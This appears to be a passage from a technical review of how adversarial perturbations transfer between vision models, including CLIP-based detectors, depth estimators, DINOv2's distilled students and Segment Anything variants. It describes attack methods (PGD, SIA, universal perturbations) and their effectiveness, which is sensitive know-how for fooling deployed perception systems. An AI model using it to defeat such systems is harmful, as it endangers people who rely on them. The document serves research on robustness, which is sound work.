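Each attack destroyed its source model's performance but lowered DenseCLIP's score by only 15% or CLIP's by only 9%. Co-Attack and SGA, two attacks designed for CLIP and related models, did little better, lowering DenseCLIP's score to 20.4 and 18.8 respectively.

This is far less transfer than between segmentation models with the same type of backbone. One likely reason is fine-tuning, since full fine-tuning also protected the classifiers that Pulfer's group attacked through their original backbone. Another is the different task, because an attack that ruins the match between an image and its caption doesn't have to disturb the features that locate a box. Liu and colleagues did not attack a detector with an unrelated backbone, so it isn't clear whether the shared pretraining contributed even to that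 15%.

The paper's own method, MT-AdvCLIP, does much better, lowering DenseCLIP to 5.1 and CLIP to 0.2%. But it adds a perturbation computed on CLIP to one already computed on the dense model, so its success doesn't show transfer to an unseen model. The same applies to ZegCLIP, whose mIoU fell by 75% under the combined attack. The results show that one small perturbation can fool both models if the attacker has both. They are also somewhat uncertain, because two tables give different success rates (78.8% and 89.8%) for what appears to be the same attack on DenseCLIP.

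### Depth estimation

The main early test of transfer between depth models produced a negative result. In 2020, Wong and colleagues attacked three models that estimate distance from a single photograph: Monodepth, its successor Monodepth2, and PackNet, which uses three-dimensional convolutions. The attacks were targeted, meaning they aimed to make the model predict a particular wrong scene, such as the same street with everything 10% closer. With a perturbation limit of 0.02 (about 5/255), they could bring Monodepth2's output to within about 0.5% of that target.

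These perturbations did not transfer between models with different architectures. Between the two Monodepth models, transfer weakened as the budget grew, which Wong and colleagues suggest may be due to overfitting. But when they optimised one perturbation on both models, it worked on each as well as a perturbation made for that model alone. The two models evidently shared weaknesses that an attack on only one did not find.

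The result is weaker evidence against transfer than it first appears. Wong and colleagues measured the error relative to the attacker's chosen scene:

$$\text{ARE} = \frac{\lvert f(x+\delta) - d^{\,t}\rvert}{d^{\,t}}$$

where $f(x+\delta)$ is the predicted depth and $d^{\,t}$ the target depth. If the target is a scene 10% farther away and the perturbation has no effect, the error is about 9%. If the perturbation instead makes the model predict wildly wrong distances, the error may be much higher, and the attack counts as an even greater failure. An attacker who only wants a wrong depth map doesn't need to hit a particular target, so these tests may underestimate the risk.

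*DepthVanish* (2025) used visible patches instead of faint perturbations. It reports that the patches affect several models that estimate depth from a pair of cameras, though some much more than others. This doesn't overturn the 2020 result for single photographs because the setting is too different.

In *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025) attacked depth models that use DINOv2 backbones. One version of their attack targets the last layer's attention, the weights that determine how much each patch of the image draws on the others, without using the depth head. It minimizes the overlap between this attention and the attention on the clean image. The table gives the RMSE on NYU-Depth v2, a set of indoor scenes, at a budget of 8/255.

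| Attack | Small DINOv2 backbone | Base DINOv2 backbone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Backbone only, through attention | 1.50 | 1.35 |
| Whole depth model | 2.60 | 2.74 |

These are all white-box results, because the attacker used the weights of the same backbone that the depth model contains. They don't test whether an attack on one DINOv2 model transfers to another. An attacker could double or triple the depth error without knowing the head, though an attack through the head added more than twice as much error. For segmentation the head made no such difference, since attacking attention alone left mIoU at 1% or less, as low as an attack on the complete model.

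### Dense students that learn from a teacher's labels

The small models described in *Depth Anything V2* (2024) would be a natural place to test inherited vulnerability in depth estimation. According to *The Fourth Monocular Depth Estimation Challenge* (2025), the developers first train a large teacher on 595,000 synthetic images with known exact depth. The teacher then labels 62 million real photographs with estimated depth, and the students learn from those labels. This is a form of output matching, with a depth estimate for each pixel instead of class probabilities.

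A limited search found no tests that attack these students, or distilled object detectors, with perturbations computed on their teachers. The search did not cover distilled segmentation models, so a direct test may exist for those.

There is some reason to expect depth students to inherit more from their teachers than students did in the ImageNet experiments, where the teacher's outputs had little weight in some teacher-student pairs and largely repeated the true label. The depth students learn from the teacher's estimates on real photographs, including its mistakes, and a training image of 518 by 518 pixels can supply up to 268,324 estimates. But neighbouring pixels usually have similar distances, so these estimates provide much less information than the same number of independent ones would. They also cover only unperturbed photographs, so the student is not trained directly on the teacher's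 responses to attacks.

If an attack made on the teacher also fooled a Depth Anything V2 student, training on the teacher's depth labels would be only one possible cause. Teacher and student both have DINOv2 encoders, and the training adds a loss that keeps the student's features close to those of a pretrained DINOv2 encoder. The smaller DINOv2 models are distilled from the largest, so the student may have acquired some of the teacher's weaknesses before it was trained on any depth labels. A control student would need the same small DINOv2 encoder, feature loss and photographs, but with distances measured by a sensor instead of estimated by the teacher.

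## DINOv2: one large teacher and three distilled students

The small DINOv2 encoders inside those depth models are also distilled students, and there are published figures on how attacks transfer between them and their teacher. Meta released DINOv2 as four vision transformers: ViT-S with 21 million parameters, ViT-B with 85 million, ViT-L with 303 million and ViT-G with 1.1 billion. It trained ViT-G first and distilled the other three from it. Pulfer and colleagues attacked all four and 14 backbones from other families, then tested each model's adversarial images on all the others.

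### How Meta distilled the students

Even the pretraining of ViT-G resembles distillation, as Oquab, Darcet and colleagues explain in *DINOv2* (2023). The model being trained receives one crop of an image and learns, without labels, to match a teacher's output for a different crop of the same image. A small extra module turns each network's features into scores for about 128,000 "prototypes", unnamed categories that emerge during training. The loss has the same form as in ordinary output matching, with prototypes in place of classes.

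A second loss of this form compares individual patches, some of which are hidden from the student and must be inferred. At this stage the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's earlier weights, so the teacher is not a separate model.

For the three smaller models, Oquab and colleagues kept this procedure but used the finished ViT-G, with its weights fixed, as the teacher instead of the running average. They also stopped hiding patches and randomly skipping layers. Each student trained for 625,000 steps on batches of 2,048 images, or about nine passes through Meta's 142-million-image collection.

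DINOv2's distillation setup should favour inheritance more than the ImageNet experiments did, because the students had no true labels to pull them away from the teacher and received a target for every patch as well as for the whole image. But their layers are narrower than the teacher's, so they couldn't start as copies of it, and the theory of subliminal learning doesn't apply to them.

Oquab and colleagues also trained a ViT-L without ViT-G as its teacher. The distilled ViT-L did better than this model on all 12 benchmarks in their comparison and nearly matched ViT-G in segmentation. The average segmentation scores were 73.4 for ViT-G, 73.3 for the distilled ViT-L and 72.2 for the ViT-L trained alone. The ViT-L trained alone is close to the independent student needed to test whether vulnerability is inherited, but the transfer experiment included only the distilled version.

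### The transfer results

Pulfer and colleagues trained a separate segmentation head on Pascal VOC for each of the 18 backbones. They ran 50 steps of PGD through each source model and its head, with a perturbation budget of 40 dB, and tested the resulting images on the other 17 models. The table shows the DINOv2 models' mIoU under these attacks.

| Attack computed on | ViT-S | ViT-B | ViT-L | ViT-G |
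|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-G (the teacher) | 55.3 | 46.5 | 35.4 | 3.8 |
| ViT-L | 59.7 | 53.1 | 3.5 | 52.4 |
| ViT-B | 56.7 | 3.6 | 57.8 | 63.1 |
| ViT-S | 3.7 | 59.7 | 62.4 | 66.1 |
| 14 models outside the family | 59.2–63.6 | 62.5–65.0 | 62.7–64.6 | 66.7–68.1 |

The last row has to be the baseline because Pulfer and colleagues give no clean segmentation scores for these heads. They report a clean mIoU of 81.4 for ViT-S, but in a different setup, where a direct attack on the segmentation output reduced mIoU to 9.2 instead of 3.7. Measuring the losses from 81.4 would make even the weakest transferred attack look very damaging.

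In the classification results, the top of each range appears to be close to the clean accuracy. Pulfer and colleagues give clean accuracies for four of the ViT-B backbones, and for each of them the least harmful attack from another model left accuracy within 2.3 points of the clean value.

ViT-L lost 27 more points under the teacher's attack than under the attack from the most damaging outside source, ViT-B lost 16 more, and ViT-S lost 4 more. The gaps for ViT-L and ViT-B are far larger than the spread among the outside sources. The gap for ViT-S is about as large as that spread, so it is weaker evidence.

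### Is it the teacher, or just a similar model?

Closeness in size doesn't explain this pattern well. Each DINOv2 model has roughly four times as many parameters as the next one down, yet the attack from ViT-G on ViT-L did far more damage than those from ViT-L on ViT-B or ViT-B on ViT-S. ViT-L is much closer in size to ViT-B than ViT-G is, but the attack from ViT-G did more damage to ViT-B (46.5, versus 53.1 for ViT-L). Against ViT-S, the attack from ViT-G did slightly more damage than the one from ViT-B and clearly more than the one from ViT-L, which did no more damage than some attacks from outside the family.

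A common teacher would produce this pattern. Suppose that each student's input gradient consists of a part that points along the teacher's gradient and an error of its own, and that the errors of different students are at right angles to each other. If students $i$ and $j$ have gradient alignments $c_i$ and $c_j$ with the teacher, then their alignment with each other is

$$\cos(g_i, g_j) = c_i\, c_j$$

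If two students had alignments of 0.5 and 0.4 with the teacher, their alignment with each other would be only 0.2. The teacher should then be the best source of transferred attacks against every student, as it was in segmentation. The teacher's attack also did the most damage to the students closest to it in accuracy. With a simple classifier added, ViT-L reached 86.3% accuracy on ImageNet, ViT-B 84.5% and ViT-S 81.1%, compared with 86.5% for the teacher, ViT-G.

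Most of ViT-G's advantage over ViT-L as a source of attacks is specific to the DINOv2 family. ViT-G's attacks left scores 6.6 points lower than ViT-L's did against ViT-B and 4.4 points lower against ViT-S. Against the other 14 backbones, the difference averaged only 0.8 points, so ViT-G's attacks are not much stronger in general.

It is harder to rule out that the largest model would be the best source even if it had taught none of the others, because it best captures what all four learn from their shared data. MSN is the only other family with three sizes and a common patch size, and its largest model was not the best source. Against the MSN ViT-S, attacks from ViT-B left 36.8 and attacks from ViT-L left 42.4. This is only one family, but it suggests that the pattern in DINOv2 doesn't come from model size alone.

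### Why transfer is stronger from large to small

Transfer between teacher and student was lopsided. The attack from the teacher, ViT-G, cut ViT-L to 35.4, but the attack from ViT-L left ViT-G at 52.4. The attacks from ViT-B and ViT-S hardly affected the teacher, leaving it at 63.1 and 66.1.

The same imbalance appears in families without a large common teacher, so it does not by itself show that weaknesses pass down from teacher to student but not back up. The next table gives each loss as a percentage drop from the highest score that any source left for the same target.

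| Family and sizes | Larger to smaller (%) | Smaller to larger (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, ViT-G and ViT-L | 45 | 23 |
| DINOv2, ViT-G and ViT-B | 28 | 7 |
| DINOv2, ViT-G and ViT-S | 13 | 3 |
| MAE, ViT-L and ViT-B | 51 | 26 |
| CAE, ViT-L and ViT-B | 65 | 51 |
| iBOT, ViT-L and ViT-B | 26 | 20 |
| DINO, ViT-B and ViT-S | 68 | 63 |
| MSN, ViT-B and ViT-S | 32 | 28 |
| MSN, ViT-L and ViT-B | 23 | 36 |

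The ratio for MAE is about the same as for ViT-G and its closest student. CAE, like MAE, learns by predicting hidden patches, and iBOT combines this with DINO's self-teaching. Only the largest MSN model does not fit the pattern. The imbalance is therefore poor evidence of distillation.

Gradient alignment is the same in both directions, so it can't explain the difference either. The cause must be something else, such as the size of the target's gradient, how far its pixels are from changing label, or how the gradients change over the 50 steps.

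The larger models are also vulnerable to direct attack, which left all four DINOv2 models below 4 mIoU. *Dithering Defense* (2026) likewise finds that larger capacity alone gives no protection in image retrieval with ViT-S, ViT-B and ViT-L. Pulfer and colleagues found that their feature attack worked better on smaller models, which they attribute to the smaller number of features. But the attack from ViT-G affected ViT-S least, even though ViT-S has the fewest features of the four, so a model that is easy to attack directly can still be hard to attack by transfer.

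### Strong transfer without a teacher

The older DINO models are a counterexample in the same results. DINO uses the same kind of self-teaching as ViT-G's pretraining. According to *Leveraging Foundation Models via Knowledge Distillation in Multi-Object Tracking* (2024), DINO's teacher and student start out identical, and the teacher's weights then become a running average of the student's. The DINO ViT-S and ViT-B therefore each had its own teacher, and neither learned from the other or from a common larger model.

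Attacks still transferred better between the DINO ViT-S and ViT-B than between any two DINOv2 models. The attack on the DINO ViT-B reduced the ViT-S to an mIoU of 17.3, and the reverse attack left the ViT-B at 21.7. Attacks between the DINOv2 ViT-S and ViT-B, which learned from the same teacher, left mIoUs of 56.7 and 59.7. Strong transfer can evidently occur without a teacher-student link, and sharing a teacher doesn't guarantee it.

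Attacks can transfer strongly even between models trained with different methods. The attack on the MSN ViT-S left the DINO ViT-S at 26.5, and the attack on the DINO model left the MSN model at 26.4. Each target lost about half its score, slightly more than ViT-L lost to the attack on its own teacher. The two models share ImageNet training data, model size and patch size.

The DINO models may be unusually easy targets. In the tests described in *Vision Transformers*, which used visible patches made on convolutional networks, the DINO ViT-B/16 was the most vulnerable model, with an attack success rate of 99.97%. The paper suggests that DINO's self-distillation may be responsible, but has no control to test this. General fragility can't fully explain the transfer in segmentation, though, because attacks from CAE and DINOv2 models left the DINO ViT-S at 50 to 54. It was vulnerable to attacks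 from particular sources, not to every perturbation of that size.

### What else the DINOv2 models share

The outside models do not share the DINOv2 family's teacher, and their training data and methods also differ. The 27-point gap for ViT-L therefore combines the effects of distillation, data and training methods, and the DINO results suggest that data and training methods can have a large effect.

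All four DINOv2 models also divide the image into 14-by-14-pixel patches, while most of the other models use 16-by-16. A shared patch size doesn't produce much transfer by itself. The largest MAE model, a ViT-H, also uses 14-pixel patches, and attacks made with it left DINOv2's ViT-L at 62.7 and ViT-G at 66.9, close to the results for the other outside sources.

A difference in patch size may still prevent transfer that would otherwise occur. The MAE ViT-B lost 51% of its score to the attack from the MAE ViT-L, which has the same 16-pixel patches, but the ViT-L lost only 11% to the attack from the ViT-H, which has a different patch size. The two I-JEPA models, which learn by predicting the features of missing blocks, also differ in patch size, and they lost only about 5% to each other's attacks. These pairs differ in model size too, so the comparison is suggestive at best. If patch size does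 matter, the 14-pixel patches that the DINOv2 models share could be one reason why attacks transfer within that family at all.

Pulfer and colleagues conclude that transfer within families is inconsistent, which is fair for the 18 models as a whole, since the two I-JEPA models share almost no weaknesses and the two DINO models share most of theirs. Transfer within the DINOv2 family is more orderly. For every pair of sizes, the larger model's attack did more damage to the smaller model than the reverse, and the teacher's attack did more damage to the students closer to it in size and accuracy.

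The ViT-L that Oquab and colleagues trained without ViT-G would help separate the effect of distillation from that of the other similarities between the models. An experimenter could compute attacks on ViT-G and try them on both the distilled and the independent ViT-L, each with its own segmentation head. The independent ViT-L is in some ways more similar to ViT-G, because both use a SwiGLU feed-forward layer and the same training settings, while the distilled models use a simpler layer and different settings. If the distilled ViT-L still lost more of its score under these attacks, the shared layer type and settings could not be the reason.

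*DINOv3* (2025) provides a second family to test. Meta distilled a teacher with about 7 billion parameters into five smaller transformers, with 21 million to 800 million parameters, again using the pretraining objective. Researchers could test whether the teacher is again the best source of adversarial examples against each student. To measure how much distillation adds to transfer, they would still need independently trained versions of those students.

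### Attacks on features and on classifiers

The segmentation attack uses the source model's head, so some of the transfer might come from similarities between the separately trained heads. Pulfer and colleagues also ran their feature attack, which needs no head, and repeated both attacks with classifiers on Imagenette. The table shows mIoU for segmentation and accuracy in per cent for classification.

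| Source → target | Segmentation attack, mIoU | Feature attack, mIoU | Classification attack, accuracy | Feature attack, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-G → ViT-L | 35.4 | 39.7 | 30.2 | 39.3 |
| ViT-G → ViT-B | 46.5 | 47.7 | 46.6 | 57.1 |
| ViT-G → ViT-S | 55.3 | 56.2 | 66.4 | 73.7 |
| ViT-B → ViT-S | 56.7 | 56.4 | 63.3 | 75.3 |
| ViT-L → ViT-G | 52.4 | 53.7 | 56.5 | 68.2 |
| DINO ViT-B → DINO ViT-S | 17.3 | 24.5 | 32.9 | 41.8 |
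| DINO ViT-S → DINO ViT-B | 21.7 | 33.0 | 43.2 | 64.1 |

In segmentation, the feature attack from ViT-G damaged the students almost as much as the attack through the head did, even though it was weaker against ViT-G itself, leaving 15.3 mIoU instead of 3.8. The shared weakness must therefore lie largely in the backbones, the part of the model that was distilled.

In classification, the attack from ViT-G cut ViT-L's accuracy to 30.2%, a loss of about two-thirds, while attacks from outside sources left it at 89% to 92%. The DINO models lost less than ViT-L to each other's attacks, 58% and 48%, whereas in segmentation they had lost more. Strong transfer without a teacher therefore occurs in both tasks, but it exceeds the transfer from ViT-G to its closest student only in segmentation.

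The classification attack also produced an exception to the rule that the teacher is the best source. Attacks from ViT-B reduced ViT-S's accuracy to 63.3%, while attacks from the teacher, ViT-G, reduced it to 66.4%. With the feature attack, the teacher was the better source, but only by 1.6 points. A slightly larger student is therefore about as useful as the teacher for attacking the smallest student.

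### What a stronger attack changes

All of these figures come from ordinary PGD with a small budget. To see how much the method and budget matter, Pulfer and colleagues computed attacks on the iBOT ViT-B classifier with a budget of 32 dB, which allows an RMS change two and a half times as large. They also tried MI-FGSM, a momentum-based method, and SIA, which applies random transformations to separate blocks of the image. Both are designed to transfer better. The table gives the accuracy of three other ViT-B models in per cent.

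| Attack computed on the iBOT ViT-B | MSN | MAE | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.8 | 71.5 | 90.5 |
| PGD, 40 dB | 74.0 | 53.5 | 85.7 |
| PGD, 32 dB | 63.3 | 44.3 | 83.1 |
| MI-FGSM, 32 dB | 42.8 | 33.1 | 69.4 |
| SIA, 32 dB | 20.7 | 17.6 | 42.1 |

The larger budget barely helped PGD against DINOv2, lowering the model's accuracy by another 2.6 points. Switching from PGD to SIA at the same budget lowered accuracy by 41 points. The feature version of SIA did slightly better, leaving accuracy at 39.2%. Pulfer and colleagues report SIA only at the larger budget, so these results don't show whether it would be equally effective at 40 dB.

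The DINOv2 models therefore resist outside attacks partly because those attacks are weak. *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) also found resistance on a different task, detecting synthetic images, where attacks computed on CLIP and Swin backbones transferred poorly to a DINOv2 detector. Attacks computed on DINOv2 transferred moderately well, succeeding 31% of the time on CLIP and 28% on Swin. But if an attacker can halve a DINOv2 model's accuracy with SIA and an unrelated backbone, not having the teacher is less of an obstacle than it appears from the 40 dB figures.

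It also means that the gap between the teacher and outside sources may depend on the attack. In the fingerprinting experiments by Lukas and colleagues, a larger budget narrowed the gap between copies and independent networks. SIA could do the same here by bringing outside attacks close to the teacher's, or it could also make the teacher's attacks on ViT-B and ViT-S much stronger and leave the gap as wide as before. The 32 dB test used only iBOT as a source, so distinguishing these outcomes would require the same attack with ViT-G as the source.

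## Segment Anything and its smaller copies

The Segment Anything Model (SAM), which Meta released in 2023, outlines the object a user clicks on without naming it. Other developers have since distilled SAM, fine-tuned it, or rebuilt it around a different kind of network. Because these models differ in what they share with SAM, testing them with perturbations made on SAM can help show whether shared weights, imitation or architecture best predicts transfer.

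SAM's image encoder, a vision transformer, turns the picture into features. A small prompt encoder encodes the click, and a mask decoder combines both outputs into a score for every pixel. The pixels with positive scores form the mask. Meta released three versions, with ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-H encoders and 91 million, 308 million and 636 million parameters. The image encoder takes 98.3% of the processing time, according to *SAM-Lightening* (2024), so most of the smaller copies replace it.

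### What each descendant takes from SAM

MobileSAM is a distilled student in the strict sense, because its developers trained TinyViT, a small transformer, to reproduce the features of SAM's ViT-H encoder. According to *RepViT-SAM* (2023), this training did not use the mask decoder. Sources differ on whether the decoder was changed at all. Zheng, Zhang and Hao (2023), in *Black-Box Targeted Adversarial Attack on Segment Anything (SAM)*, report that it stayed fixed, while *Foundational Models Defining a New Era in Vision* (2023) describes a later step that fitted it to the new encoder. The first account is probably more reliable, because Zheng's co-author Chaoning Zhang also led the work on MobileSAM.

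EfficientSAM also learns from SAM's features, but it does so before training for segmentation. Its small encoder learns to reconstruct those features from partly hidden images. HQ-SAM keeps SAM's weights and adds a small module that produces sharper masks. It comes in the same three sizes as SAM, so only the smallest contains the ViT-B encoder.

FastSAM replaces the transformer with a convolutional network, YOLOv8-seg, and uses none of SAM's weights, but it may still have learned partly by imitating SAM. Zhou, Song and colleagues note in *DarkSAM* (2024) that SAM generated the masks in SA-1B, Meta's published dataset of 11 million images. Any model trained on those masks is learning from SAM's outputs.

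### Perturbations made on the smallest SAM

Shen, Li and Wang (2024) make the widest comparison, in *Practical Region-level Attack against Segment Anything Models*. They used SAM's ViT-B version to compute perturbations for 200 SA-1B images that hide an object wherever the user clicks within a chosen region, then tested the same perturbed images on other models. Their mIoU compares the masks for the attacked and clean images at the same click, so an attack with no effect should score 100%. The table lists the models from most to least damaged at a budget of 8/255, with SAM's two larger versions for comparison.

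| Target | Its encoder | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HQ-SAM (B) | SAM's ViT-B | 51.6 | 21.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| SAM (L) | SAM's ViT-L | – | 13.4 | 4.4 | – |
| EfficientSAM (Ti) | Small, learned from SAM's features | 8.1 | 7.9 | 7.8 | 7.1 |
| SAM (H) | SAM's ViT-H | 45.0 | 17.7 | 9.3 | 11.4 |
| EfficientSAM (S) | Small, learned from SAM's features | 11.8 | 11.5 | 11.6 | 11.4 |
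| HQ-SAM (L) | SAM's ViT-L | 69.3 | 36.3 | 22.6 | 31.5 |
| FastSAM (S) | Convolutional | 40.1 | 35.1 | 25.7 | 21.4 |
| HQ-SAM (H) | SAM's ViT-H | 71.0 | 42.1 | 29.5 | 37.1 |
| FastSAM (X) | Convolutional | 67.5 | 60.2 | 55.4 | 37.8 |
| MobileSAM | Small, learned from ViT-H's features | 72.9 | 52.7 | 57.0 | 58.4 |

Shared weights explain the top row, since HQ-SAM (B) contains the attacked encoder. Its masks almost disappeared at the two larger budgets, but about half of the mask survived at 2/255. By contrast, a simpler attack of that size, made directly on SAM's own ViT-B, left it with only 3.0%. Shen and colleagues' transfer method may be weaker at small budgets, but they don't report its effect on ViT-B itself.

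The rest of HQ-SAM's results are harder to explain by the encoder. HQ-SAM (L) has the same encoder weights as SAM (L), and HQ-SAM (H) the same as SAM (H), yet the HQ-SAM versions scored 18 to 26 points higher at every budget where they can be compared. The added module evidently matters a good deal, whereas changing the head made almost no difference in the ordinary segmentation models discussed earlier.

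Imitation is an even worse predictor. EfficientSAM and MobileSAM both learned from SAM's features, but they are near opposite ends of the table. EfficientSAM's scores are also suspicious, because an eightfold increase in the budget lowered them by less than one point, and a real attack normally does more damage as its budget grows. If Shen and colleagues compared EfficientSAM's masks with masks from another model, the low scores might reflect differences that existed before the attack. Clean-image scores for each target would show whether they do, but the paper doesn't include them. Without them, EfficientSAM is poor evidence for or against inheritance.

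Architecture doesn't predict which models lose the most masks either. The small FastSAM is convolutional, but at every budget it lost a larger share of its masks than MobileSAM or HQ-SAM (H), which have transformer encoders like the source. Size is a better predictor within families, where the smaller version always lost more than the larger one. But for SAM and HQ-SAM, a smaller encoder is also closer in size to the attacked ViT-B, or identical to it. Size doesn't predict damage between families, since MobileSAM is more than 60 times smaller than the original SAM but was the least damaged model at three of the four budgets.

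### Why did MobileSAM hold up?

Shen and colleagues describe MobileSAM as somewhat resilient to stronger attacks. Its score rose slightly as the perturbation budget grew from 4/255 to 16/255. The scores of SAM (H) and the two larger HQ-SAMs also recovered a little between 8/255 and 16/255, so the extra perturbation may mostly exploit details of the source model. If feature matching simply copied a teacher's weaknesses, MobileSAM should have been among the easiest models to fool.

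The main objection is that Shen and colleagues computed the perturbations on ViT-B, a smaller version of SAM, while MobileSAM's teacher was ViT-H. MobileSAM's decoder presumably comes from the ViT-H version too, and Zheng and colleagues note that the decoders in SAM's three versions have different weights, so MobileSAM probably shares no weights with the attacked model. The test would not reveal any weakness that MobileSAM picked up from ViT-H and that ViT-B lacks.

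Other experiments give an idea of how much the three versions have in common. In *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested how well an ordinary momentum-based attack transferred between them at a budget of 10/255, with SAM having to segment everything in the image without a click.

| Attack computed on | ViT-B's mIoU | ViT-L's mIoU | ViT-H's mIoU |
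|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 5.2 | 24.1 | 35.0 |
| ViT-L | 21.1 | 4.0 | 25.1 |
| ViT-H | 29.4 | 24.7 | 6.5 |

The SAM models share many weaknesses, but attacking ViT-H directly damaged its masks far more than transferring an attack from ViT-B did. As with the depth models, it is much harder to transfer an attack that produces a chosen wrong answer than one that only damages the output. Zheng and colleagues tried to make SAM draw a mask taken from a different image. The result overlapped with the intended mask by 75.7% on ViT-B, but the same images achieved only 26.4% on ViT-L and 22.8% on ViT-H.

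The sibling objection only partly undermines the MobileSAM result. At 8/255, the perturbations that Shen and colleagues made on ViT-B also reduced ViT-H's score to 9.3%. Most of the images were therefore adversarial examples for MobileSAM's teacher, even though the attack never used the teacher's weights. MobileSAM still scored 57.0% on them. The weaknesses that ViT-H shares with ViT-B evidently affect MobileSAM less than they affect ViT-H, though MobileSAM may still have inherited weaknesses peculiar to ViT-H.

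One possible reason is that MobileSAM imitates SAM imperfectly. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *EdgeSAM* that matching the encoder's features alone fails to capture everything SAM has learned. When they also included the decoder and the user's clicks and boxes in the distillation, their student beat MobileSAM by 2.3 and 3.1 mIoU points on two standard datasets. *On Efficient Variants of Segment Anything Model* (2024) reports a similar criticism from the developers of TinySAM, another distilled version. MobileSAM's encoder had also been pretrained before it learned from SAM, so it may have kept some weaknesses and strengths from that stage.

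### MobileSAM under direct attack

The results in *DarkSAM* make it unlikely that MobileSAM held up simply because it is hard to fool. Zhou, Song and their co-authors computed universal perturbations, each a single pattern for all images, with a budget of 10/255. They tested the patterns on four datasets, this time measuring mIoU against the datasets' own masks. Averaged over all the published combinations with a single click as the prompt, MobileSAM's mIoU fell from 63.7 to 6.2, and that of SAM's ViT-B fell from 64.0 to 4.4. When the prompt was a box around the object, MobileSAM fell from 76.3 to 11.2 and SAM from 76.9 to 10.4.

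These figures probably don't measure transfer, because the researchers appear to have computed the pattern on MobileSAM's own encoder. The paper doesn't state this outright, but it says that the settings match its main experiment, in which the researchers attacked each model directly. The "surrogate" listed in the table for each result is the dataset that supplied the images for computing the pattern. The researchers also tested patterns made on SAM against HQ-SAM and PerSAM, a version of SAM adapted to particular objects, and report strong transfer. All three models used the ViT-B design. The researchers report no such test for MobileSAM.

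So MobileSAM is about as easy to attack directly as SAM, but resists perturbations computed on ViT-B. Under the earlier approximation, this is probably because its input gradients are large enough for an attacker to exploit but poorly aligned with ViT-B's. The attacks differ too much to confirm this explanation.

Measuring inherited vulnerability would require computing the attack on ViT-H and testing it on both MobileSAM and a TinyViT trained for the same task without SAM's features or masks. MobileSAM's 57.0% may look resilient next to the results for other models derived from SAM, but it could still be worse than the independently trained TinyViT's result.

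### Descendants that keep SAM's weights

The case for transfer through shared weights is stronger. Xia and colleagues attacked three models that other developers had fine-tuned from SAM, using only the public version of SAM to compute the perturbations. One is a medical model that outlines organs in CT scans. Its ViT-B encoder has low-rank corrections like those in the fine-tuned classifiers discussed earlier. The other two outline shadows and camouflaged objects, and both have ViT-H encoders with small trainable modules called adapters. The developers had fully retrained all three decoders.

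| Task and measure | No attack | Ordinary attack | Attack designed for fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organs: overlap with the correct outline (%) | 81.9 | 40.8 | 5.2 |
| Shadows: error rate (%) | 1.4 | 4.3 | 12.5 |
| Camouflaged objects: similarity to the correct mask (0 to 1) | 0.883 | 0.372 | 0.360 |

The perturbation budget was 10/255. For camouflaged objects, the ordinary attack was nearly as strong as the specialised one. Xia and colleagues point out that these photographs resemble SAM's training images and that the task is close to SAM's own. CT scans are much less like those images, and there the specialised attack made a large difference. The shadow model's error rate rose ninefold but remained fairly low, although combining the specialised attack with another method raised it to 34.0%.

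A new decoder gave these models little protection, which fits the finding that light fine-tuning leaves a backbone almost as vulnerable as before. But Xia and colleagues didn't test a medical or shadow-segmentation model built without SAM, so we can't tell from their figures how much of the damage depended on the shared weights. The specialised attack starts from a general pattern that they computed on ViT-H with 20,000 images, even when the target has a ViT-B encoder.

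A test from August 2026 covers the newest generation, SAM3, which takes a short phrase such as "red car" and outlines every matching object. In *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation*, Wang, Zhang and Yang (2026) computed a single pattern on SAM3 with a budget of 8/255 and applied it unchanged to SAM3.1. They measured the damage with mask AP, which is the earlier detection score adapted to outlines, and with cgF1, which also accounts for whether the model correctly recognises that an object is present.

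| Model | Mask AP, clean | Mask AP, attacked | cgF1, clean | cgF1, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM3, the source | 59.4 | 18.7 | 50.3 | 20.5 |
| SAM3.1 | 45.8 | 13.7 | 51.7 | 20.2 |

The attack was about as effective on SAM3.1, which lost 70% of its mask AP, as on SAM3, which lost 68%. SAM3.1 may still have most of SAM3's weights, which would explain the close match, but similar design and training could also explain it. Wang and colleagues say only that the two models have the same interface and the same way of deciding whether an object is present. The damage depends on the pattern as well as its size. Wang and colleagues also adapted six older attacks to SAM3 with the same perturbation budget, and four of them, including the one from *DarkSAM*, left mask AP between 57 and 60. Another lowered it to 47.5, and the one that Xia and colleagues designed for fine-tuned models lowered it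 to 21.8, nearly as far as the new pattern did.

*Distractors are the Real Enemy* (2026) reports a similar pattern for video, with attacks transferring among five segmentation systems that all use the large SAM2.1 model and between SAM2.1's four sizes. Neither comparison involves a distilled student.

Newer students include the family of small models for phones that Jiang (2026) distilled from SAM2 in *MobileSAM2*, and EdgeSAM, a purely convolutional student of the original SAM. Two brief searches found no study of attacks on either using perturbations made on its teacher, but such a study may exist. EdgeSAM would be an especially useful test because its developers included SAM's decoder in the distillation. If closer imitation passes on more of a teacher's weaknesses, adversarial examples made on ViT-H should fool EdgeSAM more often than they fool the same convolutional network distilled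 from the encoder alone.
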